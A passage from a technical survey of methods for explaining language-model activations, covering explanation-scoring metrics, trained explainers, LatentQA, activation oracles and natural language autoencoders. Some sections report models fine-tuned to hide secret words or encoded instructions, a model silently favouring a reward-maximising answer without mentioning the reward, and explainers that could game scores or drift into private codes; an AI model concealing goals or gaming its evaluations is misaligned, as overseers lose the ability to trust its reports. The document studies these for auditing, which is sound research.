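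Human ratings can also favour explanations that are much too broad. In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, people rated how well an explanation fitted the text they were shown, and such an explanation can fit every text a rater sees. Lee and colleagues rated GPT-4's explanations of relatively interpretable neurons at about 4.4 out of 5, while explanations of such neurons scored about 0.23 on simulation with a weaker simulator.

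Asking people to predict activations is a better test. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of units and judged whether each unit would respond to a passage. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages and correlated with the real labels at 0.81. But the units came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result is little evidence about ordinary units.

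### Checking the best explanations

Huang and colleagues took 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 and tested them in two ways.

The observational test checks whether a neuron is active on all the strings its explanation describes and on no others. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and the researchers put them into sentences to see whether they activated the neuron. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered it. Precision, the share of described strings that activated the neuron, was 0.64. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on Wednesday but not on Thursday. Recall, the share of activating strings that the explanation described, was 0.50. The mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56.

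Within this group, higher simulation scores did not go with higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). However, all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the ten excerpts. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong. But if 1% of excerpts contain "2001", five random excerpts have only a 5% chance of including one, so it will usually get a perfect score.

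The intervention test checks whether neurons with a given explanation carry the concept that the network uses. For the concept of years, the prompt is "The year after Y is". The researchers use interchange interventions between prompts with different years and check whether the answer changes to match. Groups of neurons selected by how well GPT-4's explanations scored for the concept did about as well as random groups on most tasks, with numbers the exception. Groups selected by a simple correlation between activation and the relevant tokens did far better. No single neuron changed the network's behaviour.

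This second result is less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI had stated that its explanations covered only the neuron's response to the input and not its downstream effects. But it still matters to someone who wants to edit a model, since a neuron labelled "years" may be no better a place to start than a random one.

Some explanations are too vague to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contained the phrase "related to". Another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", does not make clear whether question marks are included. Huang and colleagues suggest a programming language might be a better medium for explanations.

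### Rare units and overly broad descriptions

Suppose a unit responds to one input in 1,000, always with the same strength. One explanation is too broad and describes all of those inputs plus an equal number of others. Another is too narrow and describes only half of the inputs the unit responds to. A perfect explanation would score 1 on every measure in this table.

| Measure | Too broad | Too narrow |
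|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Overlap divided by union | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on active and inactive inputs, and for yes-or-no predictions it equals the AUROC. Half of the broad explanation's predictions of activity are false, but this barely lowers its balanced accuracy because these mistakes are a tiny share of the inactive inputs.

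*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies two sanity checks to measures for scoring explanations. Both tests start with the correct labels for a neuron's concept. One randomly deletes half of the positive labels, and the other doubles their number by adding positive labels at random. A measure passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. Of 18 measures, only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (IoU) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) passed. Recall, balanced accuracy and AUROC failed the test with extra labels, mainly because of rare concepts.

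The way inputs are sampled can make a good measure perform poorly. Correlation detected the extra labels for over 99% of real neurons when inputs were sampled uniformly, but for only 60% when half the inputs were top-activating and half were random. On neurons whose function was already known, correlation with uniform sampling was the best of all the measures at ranking correct explanations above incorrect ones, while correlation with top-and-random sampling was among the worst.

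Passing requires little, since the labels change at random and the score only has to respond to the change. But failing is serious, and it affects a common way of evaluating human-readable descriptions, which is to show people a neuron's top inputs and ask whether they fit the description. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall, so the description "any text" would get a perfect score.

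### Choosing the negative examples

Detection with equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts amounts to balanced accuracy. For the unit in the table, 100 random inactive excerpts would contain an average of only 0.1 that could show that the broad explanation covers too much. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) still uses a small balanced sample, with ten active and ten inactive examples per neuron, and reports a mean accuracy of 0.866 for a new network design. This score may well allow a fair comparison with the older design, but it is weak evidence that the explanations are precise.

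EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but random negatives rarely contain the word, so they rarely expose the error. A better test needs near misses, such as "stop" in other contexts.

Paulo and colleagues suggested using other features that point in a similar direction to find near misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows this suggestion, scoring each description on up to 50 random inactive examples and up to 50 near misses, on which a similar feature is active. It also has two language models test each other's descriptions.

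Two features may divide mathematical terms between them with no discernible principle, a problem that *DECODE* (2026) calls incoherent splitting. Scoring features one at a time doesn't reveal it, even with near misses, because each feature looks fine by itself.

### Scores without an explanation

A detection score of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds, because random explanations got a median of 0.51 in tests by Paulo and colleagues, and explanations of an untrained autoencoder's features got 0.54. The useful range is therefore much narrower than 0 to 1. Chen cites 2026 work in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights scored close to those trained on real networks.

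Chen also found that the number of marked tokens can reveal the answer to some test items. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, stores fuzzing results for GPT-2 small. Its software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive excerpts and 1.9 in active ones. A rule that only counted marks, and used the known number of marks in the inactive excerpts, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. On 500 new features, a rule without that number reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the models.

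OpenAI's simulation data has a similar weakness. Predicting activity on every token of the top five excerpts, and nowhere else, gives a mean correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations using the explanation on the same neurons.

None of this proves that the scorers relied on such rules. GPT-4 was never shown which excerpts were the top ones. When Chen gave active and inactive excerpts the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score from a Llama model changed by only 0.001. Chen also did not find that published rankings were wrong. But an absolute score is little guide to the quality of an explanation unless it beats the scores of such rules on the same items.

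Models can pass that test. Chen cut new excerpts so that the peak activation could fall anywhere in them. On these excerpts, a commercial model called Jev reached a mean correlation of 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between features. An open model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with the shuffled ones.

Random variation in scores is a separate problem. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of changing the text corpus, the sample of active examples, the explainer and the wording of explanations with the effect of changing the autoencoder's design. Together, the first four changes affected every score more than the design did. For simulation on a small model, changing the sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the design for less than 7%.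 The ten highest-scoring features on one sample overlapped with those on another about as much as expected by chance, even though average scores looked stable.

Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing was unreliable everywhere, although it agreed well with human ratings in the earlier study. Both findings can be true, since scores may follow human ratings across a varied set of explanations and still be too noisy to rank individual features. Fuzzing scores also changed when van der Ben and colleagues merely reworded the explanations, which is more worrying. Simulation scores changed little under rewording.

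### Which scores can serve as a loss

A score that is good enough to report may be bad to optimise, because an explainer trained on it will exploit whatever the score fails to penalise. Recall is the clearest case, since it does not penalise overly broad explanations. Detection and AUROC against random negatives are little better for rare units, because they barely penalise breadth. Fuzzing would reward an explainer for finding favourable wordings, and embedding scores would reward it for repeating the topic of the text. All of these scores are fine for screening explanations or for reporting alongside other scores.

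Correlation is the safest of the scores to optimise, provided that the sample represents ordinary text. Uniform sampling mostly draws inputs that don't activate the unit, so it makes sense to oversample active inputs and near misses, then weight each example to correct for the oversampling. The examples should change throughout training, and a simulator that took no part in training should do the final scoring. A trainable simulator also needs to be checked, because it can get much of its score without using explanations. When Chen trained a small simulator on Neuronpedia's excerpts without any explanations, it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with explanations.

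Even a well-sampled correlation gives 0.87 to an explanation of h1 that omits the size of the response. It also doesn't penalize length, so an explainer could raise its score by listing exceptions. To prevent this, the loss would have to include a length limit. F1 and IoU pass the same sanity checks but don't measure response size at all.

Intervention tests are better kept for reporting results, using units and prompts held out from training. They test claims about a unit's effects, which correlation cannot do, but an explanation can score well on them without predicting when the unit is active. The ablation score comes closest to testing both effects and activity, because it puts the predicted activations back into the network. It would be the natural choice of loss if it took little enough compute to run at every training step.

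## Training models to write explanations and answer questions about activations

Some researchers use a score for written explanations to train the explainer, the model that writes them. Others, instead of using a score, collect activations they already know something about, such as those of a model they have told to act like a pirate, and train the explainer to answer questions about those activations.

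### Learning from the best descriptions

In 2023 OpenAI raised its scores without training anything. It asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to an explanation, then had it revise the explanation in light of the neuron's activations on them. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, went further and trained the explainer. They work at Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, and their target network was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Their method has four steps:

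1. Find the excerpts that activate a neuron most and highlight the tokens responsible.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for 50 descriptions, varying the excerpts in the prompt so that the descriptions differ.
3. Have a simulator predict the neuron's activations on 25 other excerpts from each description, and score the description by correlation.
4. Fine-tune GPT-4o-mini to produce the winning description when it sees the neuron's top excerpts.

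If E is the set of excerpts, h₁ to h₅₀ are the candidates and r is the score, the training loss for one neuron is

L = −log p(h* | E), where h* is the candidate with the highest r

Candidate descriptions of the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron in the last layer, four of five descriptions mentioned things like technical terms or capital letters and scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth listed word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB" and scored 0.86.

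After training on the highest-scoring descriptions for 2,000 neurons, the explainer did as well with 50 attempts as the original GPT-4o-mini did with 150. Choi and colleagues then used it to describe all 458,752 neurons, taking the best of 25 attempts for each, at about $0.046 per neuron. On a sample of 100 neurons, its descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert. The expert could see the score and revise, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, so some of the explainer's advantage may come from having more attempts.

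The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the simulator was fine-tuned on data from a similar explainer, including explanations that an earlier version of the simulator had selected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that such a simulator could learn to reward patterns that people can't interpret. When they repeated the comparison with an untuned simulator, the machine still scored higher, at 0.38 to 0.34.

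The choice of excerpts is a bigger worry. Twenty of the 25 were top-activating, and that kind of mixture makes overly broad descriptions hard to detect. When Choi and colleagues used the descriptions in a tool for steering the model, they found they needed more precise ones.

Fine-tuning on winners also doesn't account for how well the winner scored. If every sampled description of a neuron is bad, the explainer still learns to copy the least bad one. It can't learn from a description that wasn't sampled, either. In the example network, suppose the candidates for h1 are "h1 copies x1", which scores 0.61, and "active when the first number is larger", which scores 0.71. Training will favour the second, although adding "and equal to the difference" would raise its score to 1.

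Preference training also uses the lower-scoring descriptions, by making the better description in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the score differences too, raising or lowering each description's probability according to how far its score is above or below average. Both methods extract more information from the same scores, but they also make the model more likely to exploit any flaw in the scoring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning with reconstruction error instead of a simulator's score.

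### Does a model explain itself best?

Transluce's explainer has to read excerpts. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers that see only a feature's direction in activation space. They insert this vector v into the explainer's input as if it were a word, and ask what kind of text activates it. The loss is

L = −log p(description | v, layer)

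In their formal set-up, the correct description is the one with the highest simulator score. In the experiments, they used existing labels from Neuronpedia, so the training data contained any errors in those labels.

Their target network was Llama-3.1-8B, and they compared copies of it with other models trained on the same task. They tested the explainers on features held out from training and on whole activations, which are unlike anything in the training data. The first column of numbers below is a language model's rating of how closely a description matched the existing label, and the other columns are simulator correlations.

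| Explainer | Match with label | Held-out features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random starting map | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted starting map | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
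| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five attempts | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that a model has privileged access to its own internals. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model, explained the target as well as the target explained itself. The 70-billion-parameter model needs a linear map to convert the target's activations into its own format, and it did much better when the researchers fitted that map in advance. Having similar activations seems to matter more than being the same model, and Li and colleagues also found that similarity between activations predicted performance. The existing labels scored only 0.43 on the simulator, so the trained explainer slightly outperformed the labels it learned from.

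They also trained explainers to predict the results of experiments on Qwen3-8B. In one task, they replaced an activation from "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and to what. Qwen3-8B predicted its own result exactly 64% of the time after training, up from 5% before, while a trained Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's result 54% of the time. In the other task, the explainer had to predict the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question. Qwen scored 83% and Llama 58%. But a copy of Qwen can find out what Qwen would answer without the hint simply by answering the question, so this result is poor evidence that it has insight into its internal steps.

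Self-explanation needs less data, which is its clearest practical benefit. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the test, and Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

### LatentQA

A description of a feature covers everything that activates it, but researchers often want to know one particular thing about a model's state. In *LatentQA*, first posted in 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained an explainer to answer questions about activations. To get questions with known answers, they gave the target network an instruction such as "Be a pirate", followed by an unrelated request such as "What color is the sky?" They then paired the network's activations with the question "How will the assistant speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate". An OpenAI model generated 16,732 examples involving personas, goals and facts stated in the prompt.

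The explainer starts as a copy of the target, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Pan and colleagues take activations from the target's layer 15, insert them at the start of the explainer and add the question. The loss is

L = −log p(answer | activations, question)

Gradient descent can minimise this directly because the answer is a fixed piece of text.

The explainer could simply copy the instruction from the activations for the words "Be a pirate", so Pan and colleagues often withheld those activations and supplied only the ones for the later request. The later activations still contain traces of the instruction, because attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones.

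In the main test, the target played one of 25 people and the explainer had to identify the person from activations on the user's messages. It was right 92% of the time when all 25 were scientists and 100% of the time for a more varied list. GPT-4, which read the whole conversation, scored 18.7 and 2.7 percentage points lower on the two lists. With a smaller target and explainer of 1 billion parameters each, accuracy fell to 12% and 30%.

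In another test the explainer had to state facts about the subject of a phrase, such as a country's currency. It got 86.9% of the currencies right, against 17.7% for a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's values. The comparison isn't fair, because an explainer that identifies Italy from the activation can supply the euro from facts it has already learned, which a probe can't do. The probe was more accurate on athletes' playing positions, with 75.9% right against the explainer's 65.2%.

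*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) could not reproduce LatentQA from the released code and trained model. Several other groups have trained working explainers on the same data, so the problem may be in the released code or model rather than in the method.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, asked whether more varied training would produce an explainer that could answer almost any question. They combined the LatentQA persona and goal data with two other kinds of task. For one, they turned existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. For the other, they trained the explainer to produce the 1 to 20 tokens before or after the passage that the activations came from. This second task can use any text, so it provides an unlimited supply of questions with known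 answers.

An activation oracle accepts one or more activations from different layers. The researchers put a placeholder token in its prompt for each one, and after the oracle's second layer they change the placeholder's own activation h to

h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the activation from the target. This rescales v to the length of h, so vectors from different layers arrive at a comparable strength. The oracle learns to predict the correct answer, as in LatentQA. With about a million examples, training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours of computing on a single high-end chip.

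Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal something. Some models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Other models followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Across four auditing tasks, oracles matched or beat every earlier method that used internals, and on three they matched or beat the best method of any kind. The oracles were not trained on any activations from fine-tuned models.

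Variety in the training data helped. Training on all three kinds of data gave the best result in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test. Adding the text-prediction task improved most results even when the total number of examples stayed at 400,000.

Oracles also make things up. They usually give an answer even when they have little evidence for it, because nothing in their training teaches them to express uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this to the LatentQA data. They think many of the dataset's answers can't easily be recovered from the activations, so the loss rewards guessing and vague replies.

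Their replacement uses the target network's own written reasoning. A language model splits a piece of this reasoning in two and writes a question about the second half. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from the network's activations on that text. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, this change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Reading activations from several layers, along with other adjustments, raised it to 0.435.

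Asking the same question repeatedly is a simple way to catch made-up answers. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. Precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained.

### Turning verbalizers into oracles

A natural language autoencoder contains a verbalizer, the model that turns an activation into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether learning to write these descriptions also prepares a model to answer questions. They took verbalizers for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, from four points in training and fine-tuned each on the LatentQA data. They compared the results with two alternatives:

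- Opus 4.6 fine-tuned on the same questions, with no earlier practice at turning activations into text.
- Opus 4.6 first trained to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation, a task called PastLens, and then fine-tuned on the questions.

All the verbalizers beat the model with no earlier practice on activations, but PastLens was often competitive with them and takes far fewer resources to train. More reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, and a verbalizer that had only learned to imitate written summaries sometimes did better than one with the full training. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from getting used to activations as an input, and less from the reconstruction objective. After two or three million examples, however, the PastLens model sometimes ignored the question and recited the preceding text.

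Simple rewording raised or lowered scores by about 10%, regardless of how the model had started out, which is enough to cast doubt on small differences between methods. The oracles also gave confident false answers. For example, one oracle answered a question about a reply on bypassing electronic locks with a made-up story about how memorable a brand name was.

### Forcing the answer through a few concepts

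An oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activation it came from. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) splits the explainer in two to make answers easier to check. An encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps the 16 that match most strongly. A decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the target network, receives these concepts and the question but not the original activation. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts it keeps have to be useful for many different questions.

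Most of the training uses ordinary web text, in stretches of 48 tokens. The target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads the first 32. The encoder compresses its activations on the second 16, and the decoder has to predict the last 16. If c is the list of concepts and s₁ to s₁₆ are the last tokens, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, c)

The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married.

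This loss rewards predicting the real text, regardless of what the target network would have predicted. If an activation encodes a mistaken belief, passing the mistake on to the decoder may even raise the loss. Huang, Choi and colleagues also tried rewarding agreement with the target's own predictions, but the concepts stopped improving sooner.

The decoder matched a LatentQA explainer on questions about users' gender and age, which neither had trained on, even though the LatentQA explainer could read the whole activation. In another test, the researchers hid requests for dangerous instructions inside a story about a dream. The concept decoder identified what the target was about to do in 50% of cases, and every other method did so in fewer than 30%. But for a more convoluted trick, the 16 concepts left out too much information, and removing the bottleneck more than tripled performance.

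The concepts are supposed to let people check surprising answers. When the target refused harmful requests, it usually mentioned the user's safety, but the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. Huang, Choi and colleagues count this as independent support, but it is weak because the same label also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on all sorts of text.

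A second case is more convincing. When asked why the target treated 9.11 as larger than 9.9, the decoder mentioned dates or times in about 30% of cases, and date-related concepts were among the strongest over 90% of the time. Earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects this error.

### The case for training end to end

Jacob Steinhardt co-authored Transluce's neuron work, LatentQA, the self-explanation study and *Predictive Concept Decoders*. *Predictive Concept Decoders* argues for training interpretability tools end to end, meaning directly on the task people want them to do. General-purpose models make limited assistants because nobody trained them for interpretability. But many interpretability tasks have results that a computer can check, such as predicting what a model will do or finding neurons whose removal stops one behaviour without affecting others. Each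 result can serve as a training signal, so the tools should improve with more computing power.

Steinhardt and his co-authors also think this will produce understanding. They argue that an assistant that succeeds at such a task must have learned something true about the target's internal structure. They add that the encoder learns to make its concepts useful to whoever reads them. If the reader were human, the concepts would have to make sense to humans, and the decoder is a rough substitute for a human reader.

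An explainer needs some information from the activations to succeed, but it may not be the information that researchers want. The explainer can reconstruct the text that the target was reading and answer from that text, which researchers call text inversion. It has then learned that activations encode the text, but perhaps nothing about what the target does with it. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles give answers without exposing any mechanism.

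### Narrow answers and leading questions

The main objection to training on known answers has two parts. Researchers can obtain such answers for only a narrow range of facts, so the explainer has to generalise far beyond its training. Barez and colleagues list this among LatentQA's technical challenges. The explainer can also sometimes guess the answer from the question alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian can guess a plausible reply without using the activation.

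The best evidence on generalisation comes from testing explainers on facts that are absent from the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced a test in which researchers fine-tune the target model on invented biographies and then show it only a person's name. An explainer that only reconstructs the input text would recover the name but not the biography. According to Karvonen and colleagues, LatentQA explainers did not do significantly better than chance on this test.

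Karvonen and colleagues built their own version and asked open questions, such as what the person's favourite food was. Their oracles averaged about 14% on three open models, compared with about 5% without training. On Claude Haiku 3.5 the oracles reached 35%, but the extra kinds of training data made no clear difference there. The oracles therefore extract some information beyond what is in the text, but not much. The highest achievable score is unknown. Linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset, but the fine-tuned models gave the right answer over 80% of the time when asked directly.

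Bauer and colleagues add a test on real reasoning, asking why a model was about to abandon a line of thought and grading the answers out of 5. The original oracle scored 1.26 from the last activation alone and 2.10 from the last 50. The higher score beat asking the same model to read the full text. They also report that some earlier results were too pessimistic. On one yes-or-no task, the oracle almost always answered "No", so its accuracy was 50%, but the probability it gave to "Yes" still separated the two kinds of case well, with an AUROC of 0.83. However, extra training on specific tasks consistently failed to beat linear probes.

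Some questions give away more of the answer than others. Asking for a secret word doesn't suggest which word it is, so the wording can't explain the 21% on that task. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. The only question was "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", and the answers helped an auditing agent identify the subject of the advice about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. The wording is much more likely to influence the answer when a yes-or-no question names a suspected motive. A simple check would be to ask the same question about activations from an unrelated input and see whether the answer changes.

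Better training data for question-answering models doesn't help when nobody knows what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions of its activations showed that it represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it hard to imagine a question that would have revealed this.

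## Training explanations by reconstructing the activation

In a natural language autoencoder, one model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in English, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, so it needs no questions or known answers.

Several people had this idea independently. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023 and called it a Consistency Lens. Slava Chalnev trained a small version at about the same time as a team at Anthropic was developing a much larger one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the larger version in May 2026.

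### From activation to text and back

Both models begin as copies of the target network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take an activation vector h from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through, and rescale it to length one. They prompt the verbalizer for four or five short snippets describing a vector, and replace the vector of a placeholder token in the prompt with a scaled-up copy of h. The verbalizer then writes its description z, which must be under 500 tokens.

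The reconstructor is a copy of the target that stops at the layer h came from. It reads z inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its activation on the last token into a guess, R(z). It has no access to h or to the text that the target was reading. The loss is the squared error

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where E is the average over activations and sampled descriptions. Researchers usually report it as the fraction of variance explained,

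FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the mean activation.

Rescaling every vector to the same length makes training more stable, but it discards the original lengths. In the example network only one unit is active at a time, so the rescaled pair (h1, h2) is always (1, 0) or (0, 1). The description "the first number is larger" is then enough for a perfect reconstruction, even though it omits the distance between the numbers, which alone determines the output. Without rescaling, the same description would explain only half of the variance. Losing the lengths probably matters less in language models, because most of them rescale the residual stream before passing it to each layer.

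### The warm start and the two updates

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a late layer as an input token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with supervised training. They cut off snippets of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 for the features most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next. Claude reads only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the activation. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from h, and the reconstructor learns to produce h from the summary. This warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

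The two models then train together. Each step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of activations and have the verbalizer sample several descriptions of each.
2. Have the reconstructor guess the activation from each description, and compute the errors.
3. Adjust the reconstructor by gradient descent. For this model the task is ordinary regression, with z as the input and h as the target.
4. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with the reward r = −‖h − R(z)‖².

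The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass back through its text. For open models, the team used a method called GRPO, which compares descriptions of the same activation. Each description gets an advantage

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and training makes descriptions with positive advantages more likely. If four descriptions earn −0.6, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.2, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Only the first and last then affect the update.

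A KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its warm start. If V is the current verbalizer and V₀ the warm-started one, training maximises

E[r] − β · KL(V ‖ V₀)

where the KL divergence measures how much V's probabilities for the next token differ from V₀'s, and β sets the price. The team also applied a logarithm to the error when computing the reward. Informal experiments suggest that leaving this out makes training slower but the writing better at the same FVE.

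### Why the text stays readable

A private code would satisfy the loss just as well as English. For the example network, the verbalizer could write "cat" when h1 is active and "dog" when h2 is active, and the reconstructor would soon learn to decode these words. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs collapsed into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

After the warm start, the verbalizer writes English summaries and the reconstructor has learned to read them. A verbalizer that drifts into a code will therefore probably lose reward at first, and the KL penalty also discourages the drift. The verbalizer could also make reconstruction easy by copying out the target's input. It sometimes quotes whole sentences, but it can't copy everything, because many activations come from texts longer than the maximum description length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that with enough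 optimisation the text would still eventually degenerate.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers retrained the method on the open model Qwen2.5-7B with altered warm starts. In one run, they ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer dropped the sentence within 100 of 780 training iterations, presumably because it took up space without carrying information about the activation. In another run, they used deliberately false summaries, and the final FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for normal summaries. Training on reconstruction therefore removes useless text but does little to make the explanations accurate.

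### What training improves

The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor.

Much of the reconstruction seems to depend on describing the most recent token. When *How robust are natural language autoencoders* kept only the last paragraph of each warm-start summary, which covers that token, the FVE still reached 0.67. But the reconstructor also responds to the content of the paragraphs. *Some observations about NLA explanations* found that, in the released autoencoder for Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, replacing a paragraph with one from a random explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting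 it.

To check whether the descriptions became more informative, the Anthropic team used five tests where they could anticipate what the activation should contain, such as a user's gender or occupation. Scores rose on all five for all three models, but some gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score on the classification test went from 83% after the warm start to 86% at the end. FVE is also a poor guide for comparing models, because Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE but did best on four of the five tests. A language model that read the original text would probably score highly on all five, so the tests can be used to compare autoencoders but not to show that an autoencoder is needed.

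The method takes a lot of compute, both to train and to use. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips (576 chip-hours) to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens of output. The team considers much longer transcripts impractical.

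### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

If a description captures something the network uses, editing the description should make it possible to change the network's behaviour in a predictable way. The team tested this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the descriptions at the line break already mention rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ = R(z_new) − R(z_old), and added it to the activation at the line break:

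h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When the strength α was 0.5 or more, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", in roughly equal numbers. But the researchers put the success rate at only about 50%, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

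Since the new description contains the word "mouse", Δ may simply make that word more likely. A second test avoids this problem. The system prompt gave Opus a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model at a single token of the prompt. Odd answers became more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector.

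Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief that came before the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt with the same content. The weaker reading is safer because Δ depends only on the two texts, so an invented description that mentioned the reward might have produced a similar vector. The behaviour also varies with small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur when the team used the public version of the model.

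### Replies in the wrong language

Besides replying to English prompts in Russian, early versions of Opus 4.6 also switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The team took one transcript for each of the five languages and counted how often the descriptions named each language. The descriptions persistently named the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This makes it unlikely that the verbalizer was naming languages at random.

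The Russian transcript contained the word "vodka", which might have prompted the switch. But the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They began to suspect faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is good evidence for the suspected cause, though retraining the model without those examples would be a firmer test.

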